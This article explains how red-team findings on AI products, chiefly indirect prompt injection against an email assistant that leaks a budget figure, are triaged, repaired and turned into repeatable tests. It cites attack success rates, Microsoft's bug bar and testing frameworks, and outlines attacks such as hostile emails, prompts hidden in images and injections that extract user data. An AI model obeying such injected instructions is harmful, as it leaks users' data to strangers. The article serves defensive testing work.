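# From red-team findings to safeguards in deployed AI products

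## Models, platforms and applications, and what red teaming finds in each

Red teaming means trying to make an AI model or product fail, to find its weaknesses before other people exploit them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the name to the US military, which by the 1960s was using "red teams" to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The term later spread to computer security, and AI companies now use it for work that ranges from an afternoon of hostile questions to months of attacks by experts. The findings protect people only once someone changes the model, the product or the service that connects them, and checks that the change worked.

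### An email assistant in three layers

An assistant that reads a person's incoming email, summarises it on request and can send messages for them has three layers. The model layer is the trained language model, without filters, tools or a user interface. The platform layer is the service through which developers reach the model and build on it, including the filters, logging, identity checks and account controls that its customers share. The application layer is the finished product, which combines the model with its instructions, its access to the mailbox, the tool that sends mail, the permissions on that tool and the screen where the user reads the summary. Because it acts through a tool, the assistant is also an agent. A safeguard is any measure, in any of these layers, that prevents, detects or limits harm from misuse or attack.

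The assistant's user might attack it with a jailbreak, which is input that gets it to do something its rules forbid, such as drafting a fraudulent message. A stranger can also attack it, without logging in, by sending the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant. If the assistant follows them against the user's interest, for example by forwarding a confidential figure, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, and the user may never notice it. Web pages, shared documents and calendar entries can also carry such instructions.

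The usual measure of either attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose a tester sends 200 hostile emails, 20 for each of ten tasks such as "summarise my last two messages", and two of the emails work, on different tasks. The attack success rate is then 1% if she counts attempts and 20% if she counts tasks.

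In 2025, Microsoft issued a vulnerability notice, CVE-2025-32711, for an indirect prompt injection by email against one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. An attempt counted only if the assistant retrieved the hostile email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model called the sending tool with the right address and content. The first phase, which ended in February 2025, drew about 371,000 submissions against Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, two models that were small even then.

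In roughly 24,400 cases the model produced exactly the tool call that the attacker wanted. The defences flagged about 21,400 of those, and 3,000 got through. The attackers' success rate was therefore about one in 15 attempts when judged only by the model's behaviour, but less than one in 100 for the whole application. The filters also affected the model figure, because participants were writing emails to get past them, and the emails that went undetected triggered the tool far less often than the ones that were caught. Success rates were much higher when counted by team. On the task that required the attacker to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried to beat a text classifier (a separate model that labels emails as attacks or not) eventually did so, as did 17% of the teams that faced all the defences together.

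### What testers can find at each level

A tester who has only the model can paste a hostile email into it and see what it says, or whether it writes out a call to the sending tool. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, a training text for practitioners, recommends attacking the bare model to learn its limits and how people could misuse it, early enough for the findings to inform later versions. Microsoft's experts did this for Bing Chat, the company's search chatbot, by attacking the underlying GPT-4 before the product existed. Other testers then attacked the application.

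The other reason to start with the model is that a repair there can help every product built on it at once. A technique that defeats the model under the email assistant may also defeat the homework tutor and the coding tool that other companies have built on the same model, and repairing only the email assistant would not help their users.

A model-level tester cannot learn what would have happened next, because that depends on the finished product. The tester doesn't know whether the application would have carried out the call, whether the assistant can send to any address or only to known contacts, or whether it reads one person's mailbox or the whole company's. The interface may show the user each outgoing message for approval, or it may send messages silently. An outdated program that opens attachments may also have a security hole that has nothing to do with AI.

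This is the core of the argument by Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. They separate three things:

- A model is a neural network trained to perform some behaviour.
- A product is an application that puts a model to a particular use.
- A system is one or more products together with their surroundings: monitoring, engineering staff, users and the rest of the environment.

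Their "product" is the application layer described above. They have no separate word for the platform, whose account controls and logging would fall mostly under "system". The wider term is useful because some defences exist only at the system level. For example, a company can notice that one account keeps sending harmful requests and ban it, which testing single replies would not reveal.

Wang and colleagues want red teams to test a product against its own safety specification, which states what the product must and must not do. They argue that harm depends on how a product is used. A tool that helps novelists may need to write scenes that a mathematics tutor for children should refuse. The email assistant does not fail if it includes a rude word in its summary of a rude email, but sending a polite message to the wrong recipient may be a serious failure. A general list of forbidden topics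 would get both email cases wrong. With a specification such as "never reveal the content of one message to the sender of another", testers know what to look for and developers can check whether a repair has worked.

The company writes the specification, which is a worry because, as Wang and colleagues mention, a firm may profit from a product that is addictive and bad for vulnerable users. They ask testers to probe beyond the specification, though their stated reason is that it may have gaps and cannot cover threats that arose after the company wrote it. They also concede that researchers need an explicit standard of harm, perhaps one that the whole industry shares, to judge risks to society at large, which seems right. The specification is a good starting point for a test plan, but it is too narrow to set the limits of testing.

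They also advise testing each safeguard alone as well as in combination, since a strong one can hide a weak one. If the model and an external filter catch and miss the same attacks, using both may be no better than using either alone. They warn against trusting scores, too. If a team makes only one attempt and it succeeds, the team reports a failure rate of 100%. If it then adds 99 attempts that fail, it reports 1% for the same model.

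### Why results do not carry over

There is fairly strong evidence that a good result on the model does not guarantee a good result in the product. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, compared GPT-4o in a chat window with GPT-4o controlling a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attack success rose from 12% in chat to 74% in the browser when testers simply asked for the harmful act, and to 100% when they combined several attacks. GPT-4o is an old model, and the exact figures have little bearing on current ones. Still, the same model complied in the browser with requests it refused in chat, which is what Wang and colleagues mean when they write that tools can make a safe model dangerous.

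In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for attacks that work on a bare model but fail in an agent built on it, and for the reverse. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with 38 harmful requests that it refused when asked plainly. After up to four rounds of automatic rewording, 15 of the 38 (39.47%) succeeded against the bare model. The researchers then used the same model in a sales-analysis assistant made of six cooperating agents, and inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in its work. The prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average when they arrived as a user's message, and 40% of the time when they arrived as a tool's output.

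To test the opposite direction, Wicaksono and colleagues took 15 of the requests that had failed on the bare model and reworded them from scratch inside the agent, with its conversation history and tool results visible. On average, 46% of these succeeded at points where the agent was using a tool, and 37% succeeded elsewhere. They call these weaknesses "agentic-only".

That label is slightly overstated. The attack inside the agent ran for five rounds and the attack on the bare model for four, and a second run against the bare model might have succeeded on some of the same requests. Chance also had a large effect. When the researchers reused a successful prompt at the same point in the agent, its success rate fell by 50 to 80%, so a prompt that fails when moved from model to agent may have failed by chance. The variation within the one application is a more reliable result. Success with the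 same 15 prompts ranged from 13% at the most resistant point to 87% at the weakest. All of these results come from one model, at its lowest reasoning setting, in one test application.

The study is also limited because an automatic judge scored the model's text rather than the harm the agent did. The difference is large for an email assistant, since an alarming paragraph that is never sent is not a leak. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, therefore evaluates the agent's whole course of action rather than a single reply.

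Changing the application around a fixed model can also lower the risk. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their challenge on GPT-4o, and 58% succeeded in the email assistant. When the researchers gave the model new instructions and the role of a coding and data-analysis agent, the same prompts succeeded 37% of the time.

Filters can do much more than that. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents against an automated attacker that adapted over 100 attempts in each environment, and measured the share of attacks encountered by each model that succeeded. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% of the time against the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards reduced these rates to 2.0% and 1.4%. The weaker model with good safeguards was therefore a safer product than the stronger model without any. Anthropic was evaluating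 its own products, but the results are directly comparable.

The surface on which a model operates can affect its vulnerability to attack more than anything else. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, says that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and repeated attempts raised that rate steeply. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of an assistant that operates a webmail page.

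Newer models have narrowed the gap on the surfaces that their makers test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. But the model's behavior still depends on the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 records that it handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's own chat product, than through the developer interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives a model). The difference came from the safety instructions on claude.ai, so a company that builds an email assistant on the developer interface has to write its own.

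That company also cannot count on finding a published test that resembles its product. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four developers had issued by late spring 2026. Anthropic reported prompt-injection tests on four surfaces, OpenAI on one (connectors, which link a model to outside services), Meta on one set of agent tasks, and Google on none. The platform's own testing is not a substitute either. Microsoft has red-teamed its hosted OpenAI models and put content filters around them, but it still tells customers to red-team their own applications because each one's context is unique.

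### From a finding to a retest

More testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises from the first years of generative AI, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, but no developer withheld its model as a result. The purpose of the exercises was often vague, and developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems had gone away. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming verges on "security theater" when companies and governments present it as an answer to every risk.

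Their evidence is from 2024 and earlier, concerns mostly models rather than products, and rests on what companies chose to disclose, so it may leave out things that happened in private. But the questions they propose for future exercises are still the right ones: what level of risk is acceptable (decided before the test starts), who is in charge of the repair, and how anyone will check that it works.

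The answers give the order in which to work on the email assistant. Suppose a tester sends an email that makes the assistant forward a budget figure to a stranger.

1. The tester records the type of attack, the model version, the assistant's instructions and permissions, and what actually left the mailbox.
2. The team decides where to intervene: further training for the model, a filter on the platform, a narrower sending permission in the application, or several of these.
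3. Someone turns the finding into a test that the team can run again after every change.
4. Once the repair is in place, the team reruns the original attack, along with ordinary emails to make sure that the assistant still does its job.
5. New attackers, who know about the repair, try to get round it.
6. After release the company watches live use, and whatever it catches there goes back to the first step.

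Abdelnabi and colleagues went through much of this cycle in public. After the first phase of their challenge, they updated the classifier, rewrote the instructions for a language model that judged incoming emails, blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks and made several other changes. They then reopened the contest and received another 90,916 submissions, none of which beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. Because the organisers had changed so much at once, they could not tell how much each change had helped. The attackers had also improved. The original text classifier caught 60% of the emails that triggered the sending tool in the first phase, but only 42% of those from the second.

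## Deciding where to fix a red-team finding

A red team that makes an email assistant leak a budget figure has shown that something is wrong, but not what to change. Triage is how a team decides what to change, and it has eight steps: reproduce the finding, record the full configuration, judge the severity, trace the cause, list the layers that could fix it, choose among them, name an owner and set a retest. A team that skips the first five steps will probably choose a layer it already controls.

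### Reproducing and recording the finding

An attack that worked once may not work again, as Wicaksono and colleagues found when they reused successful prompts. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, which invites outside researchers to report flaws, accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for sorting outside reports but too strict for a company's own findings. Suppose a hostile email works one time in 20. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance of at least one success. A tester who reruns the same attack ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes and may close the case. The tester should record the success rate and the number of attempts.

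Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) classifies 4.5% of the AI cases from 2025 as "no repro", meaning investigators could not reproduce the problem. Some of those may have been real attacks with low success rates.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a testing platform that saves the attack text, the response, the attack strategy, a severity rating and a link to the whole conversation for each finding. Its logs also identify the model. An application developer also needs a record of the version of the standing instructions, the filters and their settings, the tools and their permissions, and the data that the assistant could read. Otherwise, if the attack later stops working, nobody can tell whether the fix or an unrelated change stopped it.

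Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out how Microsoft's AI red team organises its findings. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, some of them bare models and others complete applications. It describes each attack with five components:

- The system is the model or application under test.
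- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary user.
- The tactics, techniques and procedures are the stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps needed to repeat it.
- The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- The impact is the resulting harm, such as stolen data or dangerous advice.

The actor need not be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it. Separating weakness from impact is especially useful in triage, because a team needs to know the impact to judge how urgent a repair is and the weakness to work out where to make it.

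### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft rates security flaws against published tables called "bug bars". Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine-learning supplement to the company's ordinary bug bar, and Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a bug bar for AI products.

For prompt injection, the rating depends on what the attacker gains, what the victim has to do, and how easy the flaw is to exploit. Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction by the victim. If the victim must click something, the rating falls to Important. Under its bug bar for online services, Microsoft gives priority to fixing flaws with either rating.

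The same weakness in a model can therefore be rated Critical in one product and Important in another. It is more severe in an assistant that sends email without asking than in one that waits for the user to press "send", so a developer can lower the rating by adding that button, without changing the model. This seems right in principle, though people who approve 20 messages a day may stop reading them.

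Microsoft rates leaks through the model itself by how sensitive the data are. It rates reconstruction of training records Important if the records are confidential and Low if they are public. It does not treat extraction of a product's system prompt as a vulnerability, so a developer should not keep secrets in the prompt.

Microsoft's bug bar for Windows has a rule that would also suit agents. If an attacker can combine a flaw with intended behaviour to cause a more serious kind of harm, Microsoft gives the flaw the higher rating. For example, an assistant's tendency to obey instructions in emails may look minor on its own, but an attacker could do more harm with it if the assistant is designed to send mail.

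Microsoft's bug bar has no severity scale for harmful content. Microsoft only decides whether a report is in scope, taking into account the depth of the answer, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the product. A product team can therefore use the bug bar to rank two injections, but not to decide whether a dangerous answer about self-harm should take priority over both. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* does rate harmful-content findings, by combining the type of goal with how fully the model complied, though compliance isn't the same as harm.

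Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In its breakdown of cases, Microsoft classed 28% as "not a vulnerability", 7.4% as "not a safety harm" and 21.3% as information disclosure. It attributes the 28% to researchers still learning what the bug bar covers. Microsoft may also have defined the bar too narrowly, but outsiders cannot tell without examples of rejected cases.

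### Who decides what counts as harm

Tests of content depend heavily on the judgement of the people who assemble and score them. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of attacks on language models. Ten had reused existing datasets, often adopting the original definitions of harm along with the data. One interviewee concentrated on requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a public set of attacks, because he disagreed with their labels. A third, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

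These decisions are defensible, but each can change a model's failure rate on the data, and someone who sees only the final percentage will not know about them.

Interviewees also struggled to decide whether an attack had worked. Some replies opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful answer. Others went along with a dangerous request but gave fictional instructions that would not have worked. There were too many replies for people to read, so practitioners often used language models as judges. One complained that the same prompt could get different scores on different runs. Eight of the 22 had people check at least some results. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, and 19 had studied only single exchanges rather than whole conversations.

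The study is weak evidence of how companies triage findings, since 15 interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry. It does show why a company should check whether a public dataset's categories fit its product and users before treating the labels as severity ratings.

### Tracing the cause

Red teams sometimes find flaws in AI products that have nothing to do with AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application that used generative AI and an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. A tester posing as a hostile user uploaded a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal resources outsiders should not reach. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, could have given an attacker greater privileges inside the system.

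Retraining the model would not have helped, because the flaw was in FFmpeg. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which limits what an attacker could do with the next flaw.

In other cases the model is at fault. The same red team tested a model that accepts images and text, and found that it usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared as writing inside an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training.

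In one operation, the testers used a prompt injection to discover the application's internal functions and a second to make it write a script that called them. They then ran the script to extract private user data. Blocking any of these stages would have stopped that particular attack, so the most obvious flaw was not necessarily the best one to fix first.

A team can often find which part of a product caused a failure by changing one part at a time. It can run the same attack with the filter off, then with a different model, and then call the tool directly. If the tool does something dangerous when a tester calls it directly, training the model better will not make the tool safe.

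### Comparing the possible repairs

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a single weakness may need several repairs. They do not measure how quickly repairs in different layers take effect or how easily attackers bypass them, so the comparison below is a judgement based on how each repair works.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Cost to legitimate users | Ease of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Usually weeks or months, and only the model provider can do it for a closed model | Every product that adopts the new version | The model may refuse harmless requests or get worse at other tasks | Moderate: attacks become harder, but new wording may still work |
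| Platform filter | Hours or days for a changed setting, longer for a new classifier | Every product that uses the filter | Wrongly blocked requests and some delay, across many products | Moderate to high if attackers can keep rewording |
| Application permissions or interface | Hours for a simple restriction, weeks for a redesign | One product | Fewer features or more approval steps | Low if ordinary code enforces the limit, higher if it depends on users reading warnings |
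| Account action | Minutes once someone has identified the account | One account or a group of linked ones | None for most people, severe for anyone banned by mistake | High if attackers can easily open new accounts |
| Ordinary software patch | Hours or days if a corrected version exists | Every installation that applies it | Usually small, though an update can break other features | Low for the patched flaw, with no protection against different ones |

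Retraining has the widest reach, but it cannot guarantee how an agent will behave. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and may reveal any private information in that input. For an email assistant, this is a strong reason to restrict the sending tool first.

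The advice is much less useful when the text itself does the harm. A chatbot can give a dangerous reply to someone in distress even if it has no tools, so fixes for these failures have to come mostly from better training and filters.

Account action suits repeated misuse by a logged-in user but does little about indirect prompt injection.

The speed of a fix also matters. A developer can switch off a feature today and spend a month building a better repair, as long as someone records the shutdown as temporary and remembers to review it.

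### The MAI-Image case

Microsoft describes adding several layers of safeguards to its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. Before testing, the developers filtered the training data to reduce the models' exposure to harmful material, including explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery.

The team first tested MAI-Image-1 without external filters. The raw model produced some images that broke Microsoft's rules, especially in response to jailbreaks. The team then switched on classifiers that screened both the user's text and the finished image. Another component rewrote prompts so the generator could handle them better, which Microsoft says also reduced risk.

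The team ran an internal collection of attacks with these filters on. A small group of images needed closer review, so the team added more detectors to catch similar cases. It then tested the enlarged set on a public benchmarking platform, where the filters blocked additional images. Microsoft describes the remaining cases as highly ambiguous.

The final round for MAI-Image-1 concerned children. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline" does not mention children, but the model might include them. The team made the relevant filter stricter so that the product would depict children less often. In return, they accepted more false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks. This is probably reasonable when the possible harm is so serious, but the same threshold would be harder to justify for something like cartoon violence.

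MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. Reviewers examined more than 2,000 of its images and found very few that might be harmful. One showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Because such images appeared only occasionally, the team judged the risk to be low and kept the existing safeguards.

Microsoft added more safeguards when it made MAI-Image-2 available elsewhere. On Foundry, its platform for developers, it added classifiers for requests and outputs, protections against misuse and stricter filtering of images involving children. For consumer applications such as Bing Image Creator, teams checked inputs, used system messages to encourage the model to be cautious in doubtful cases, and used automatic judges to scan the finished images. They also told users how to report harmful content.

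Every fix that Microsoft describes as a response to a test was made outside the model. That made sense because it was faster, but the product therefore depends on the filters to contain any weaknesses testers found in the raw model.

The main omission in this account is the share of attacks that succeeded against the raw model, after the first filters, after the added detectors and after the final adjustment. Without those rates, "strong baseline performance" could mean one bad image in 100 attempts or one in 100,000. The account also omits how many attacks the team ran at each step and whether it used the same ones throughout. It gives no false-positive rate from before or after the team tightened the child-safety threshold, and no indication that people who knew how the finished filters worked then tried to beat them.

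Microsoft says that the system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children in tests of MAI-Image-2, but it does not give the number of attempts, which determines how strong this evidence is. No failures in 30 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. With 30,000 attempts, that upper limit would fall to about 0.01%. To show what each safeguard contributed, a company should run the same set of attacks and the same set of harmless requests after every change, and publish the results of both.

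### Naming an owner and setting the retest

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This keeps the testers from judging their own fixes, but a finding can get lost between the two groups. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams may also pass a report between them, depending on its scope and who owns the problem. One named person should therefore stay responsible for the finding until it is closed, even if several teams have to make changes. If the flaw is in another company's model, the application developer can report it to the provider, but still needs someone to protect the application in the meantime.

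The retest should look for new problems the repair has introduced, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) advises. The owner should choose the retest before the repair begins, because it is tempting to pick an easy one afterwards. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models and has since built RAMPART, a tool for repeatable safety and security tests.

### Triaging the leaked budget figure

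Suppose the tester copies the assistant's setup into a test account and repeats the attack 50 times, asking for a summary of the inbox each time. The figure leaves the mailbox in 11 of the 50 attempts, a success rate of 22%. She saves the email, the full configuration and a log of every call.

The team rates the flaw Critical under Microsoft's bug bar because the attacker obtains another user's data. The attack works only after the victim asks for a summary, but that is the normal use of the product, and the victim never has to click on anything suspicious. Someone could count the request as an interaction and rate the flaw Important instead, but the repair would still go near the top of the queue.

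To trace the cause, the tester switches off the filter and finds that the success rate barely changes, so the filter was doing little to stop this attack. She then gives the same email to the model on its own, and it still writes out the call to the sending tool. Finally, she calls the tool herself with an outside address, and it sends the message without requiring approval. The model follows instructions it should ignore, and the tool accepts any recipient.

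The application developer can restrict the sending tool immediately. The model provider could retrain the model, but that would take too long to be the only response. The platform could improve its filter, though the attacker could reword the email. Blocking the sender would achieve little because the attacker could easily get a new address, and there is no outdated component to patch.

That afternoon, the developer limits the tool to addresses already in the user's contacts, using a rule in ordinary code that the model cannot override. The restriction is inconvenient for people who want the assistant to write to new clients, and it leaves a gap because an attacker might control a contact's account. So over the next two weeks, she replaces it with an approval screen that shows the recipient and full text of every outgoing message. This is stricter than the rule in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork,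 which can skip approval if the user gave permission in the original request. She also sends the attack to the platform's filter team and the model provider.

The engineer in charge of the sending tool owns the finding. He retests it with 50 runs of the original email, a set of reworded versions and 200 ordinary requests, some of which ask the assistant to send legitimate mail. Ten runs of the original would be too few, because with a 22% success rate, an unrepaired assistant would pass all ten about 8% of the time. He records how often the model tries to send the figure and how often the figure gets out. If the approval screen stops every message but the model still tries in about one run in five, he can lower the severity and leave the finding open for the filter team and the model provider.

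## Turning findings into repeatable tests of the product

The engineer's retest shows whether the email assistant leaks the budget figure on the day of the repair. The leak could return later if the model provider releases a new version or a colleague connects the assistant to shared documents. Programmers call this a regression and guard against it with continuous integration (CI), in which a server runs a set of tests whenever someone changes the code and can block the change if a test fails. A red-team finding can become one of these tests, but it takes more preparation than an ordinary bug because the same email may trigger the leak on one run and not on the next.

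### From one email to a test

The tester first needs a wider range of variants than the reworded emails in the engineer's retest. She changes the language and the supposed sender, moves the instructions from the body of the email to an attachment or a calendar invitation, and varies what the user asks the assistant to do.

Microsoft's incident responders have used this approach on a reported vulnerability. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, they generated 100 variants of it, measured how well each worked, applied fixes and retested them all. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, said this took hours instead of weeks, while CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft's new red team combo AI agents* puts the saving at a week's work. Neither article gives the share of variants that worked before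 and after the fixes, which would be more useful than the time saved.

Next, the tester defines success as an event that a program can detect, such as "The assistant called the sending tool with an address outside the company." A program can check the log for that call, but "The assistant was careless with confidential data" is too vague to check.

Each attack also needs a matching harmless task, such as one where a colleague's email asks for the same budget figure and the user tells the assistant to send it. Otherwise an assistant that never sends anything would get a perfect score.

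### How RAMPART runs it

RAMPART is an open-source framework for tests of this kind. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes it as a way to turn red-team findings and incidents into tests that run on every change. Developers write the tests in pytest, a common Python testing tool, and add an adapter, a short piece of code that connects the framework to their agent. RAMPART's most mature tests cover indirect prompt injection. These tests plant hostile text in a document or mailbox, send the agent an ordinary request such as "summarise the quarterly reports", and check what the agent does. Each test then restores the original content so that the planted text cannot affect the next test.

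The checks can cover the agent's reply, the tools it called and side effects such as web requests. Microsoft's *Overview* of RAMPART explains how one check can serve two purposes. A call to the sending tool means that the agent was unsafe in an attack test, but safe in a "probe", which tests for behaviour the developer wants. If the test equipment breaks down, RAMPART records an error instead of either verdict. Counting crashes as safe runs would inflate the agent's safety scores.

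Microsoft's developer guide, *Authoring Tests*, warns that some adapters pass on only the agent's text. With these adapters, a check for tool calls always returns "not detected", so the assistant could forward the whole mailbox and still pass. One way to catch this is to run the test on a deliberately unprotected copy of the assistant and confirm that the test fails.

RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. Microsoft gives 80% as an example, and the sample tests in its guide combine that threshold with three runs. All three must be safe, since two out of three is only 67%. The unrepaired email assistant, which leaked the figure in 22% of attempts, would still pass about 47% of the time. Adding runs doesn't help much if the threshold stays at 80%. With 50 runs, the assistant would pass about 44% of the time. This matters because developers often copy example settings.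 For a leak that the team has rated Critical, no message should leave the mailbox in any run. The team can set a looser limit for attempts that the approval screen stops.

Microsoft wants product engineers to write and run these tests themselves and to treat failures like any other bug. This should bring lessons from red-team reports into daily work. However, the engineer who designed a fix may also choose the variants used to test it, so someone from the red team should review those variants.

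### Tests that start from a rule

RAMPART works best when the team already knows what attack it is worried about. ASSERT, another open-source framework from Microsoft, starts from a written rule. Its name stands for Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing, and Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes four stages:

1. A language model expands the rule into definitions, edge cases and an editable list of permitted and forbidden behaviours.
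2. ASSERT generates test cases, both harmless and hostile, across conditions that the developer chooses, such as the type of task or the tools available.
3. It runs the cases on the model or agent and records tool calls and intermediate steps as well as the final reply.
4. A language model judges each run and cites the rule and the action behind its verdict.

The first stage should raise awkward cases for the email assistant's rule against revealing the content of one message to the sender of another. For example, if the assistant learns from one email that the user is away on Tuesday, may it tell someone else who asks for a meeting that day? A person has to decide, preferably before the framework generates hundreds of tests that depend on the answer.

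Microsoft compared ASSERT with a more direct method of generating tests from the same written intent, across five kinds of behaviour and three target models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour, found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting, and produced about half as many cases on which every model behaved alike. These results are encouraging, but Microsoft ran the study against its own baseline and reports only ratios. Microsoft also warns that vague rules produce vague tests, and that generated conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use.

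Other tools do related jobs. Microsoft built RAMPART on PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which it released in 2024 for security researchers looking for unknown weaknesses in finished systems. It has also built PyRIT into a testing agent on its Foundry platform. The open-source scanner garak, which NVIDIA maintains, sends a model many known attacks and reports which ones succeed. It is a quick first check, but it isn't tailored to a particular product's rules. AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, tests agents in simulated settings such as email and banking, with hostile instructions hidden in the data. It measures both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

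### How many runs are enough

Suppose a hostile email works with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 100, it is about 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
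|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 99.8% |

The same formula gives the highest true rate that is still plausible after a test with no successes. If the true rate is 1%, a team that makes 300 independent attempts will see no successes about 5% of the time, so a clean result rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. For n runs, the upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the engineer's 50 runs of the original email are all clean, he can rule out only rates above about 6%.

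An attacker who sends 100 emails exploiting a flaw that works 1% of the time will probably succeed at least once, even though 300 test runs might not have revealed the flaw. To show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts have no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the team would need about 5,800 test runs without a successful attack. Restricting the sending tool in ordinary code and testing that the restriction works will often take less work.

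Red-team attempts are often not independent, and they rarely have the same probability of success, p. For example, suppose 100 different emails have an average success rate of 2%. If each email works 2% of the time, about 87 of them will succeed at least once when each is sent 100 times. If two always work and the other 98 never do, the average is the same, but only those two will succeed, however many times each email is sent.

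Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this in an experiment at Microsoft Research, described in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times at each of 49 settings for how the models pick words. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at almost every setting. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as word choice became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

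Runs can fail to be independent for other reasons. Attackers learn from failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. A platform that bans an account after three suspicious emails makes later attempts less likely to succeed. If the system stores and reuses its replies, 300 runs may amount to one run copied 300 times. A mailbox that still holds yesterday's attack can also change today's result. Even 300 independent runs of one email provide little evidence about emails with different wording, so the team should spread its runs over many variants and report each variant's rate as well as the overall rate.

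False alarms add up across tests. If a collection has 40 tests and each fails by chance 2% of the time, at least one will fail in about 55% of runs. Engineers may get used to rerunning the tests until everything passes, and then a real leak that shows up in only a few runs will get through too. A team can avoid this by counting every run, including reruns.

### When scores mislead

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are worth comparing only if they measure comparable things and measure them accurately. Many published comparisons don't measure comparable things. For example, Huang and colleagues reported that one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival method. But the first method had 392 tries at each request, while the second produced a single reply. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has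 a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a much cruder attack, repeating 160 plain requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a very random setting. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, and Llama 2 is now very old. But the experiment is a good reason to include plain repetition as a baseline in any test that allows many tries.

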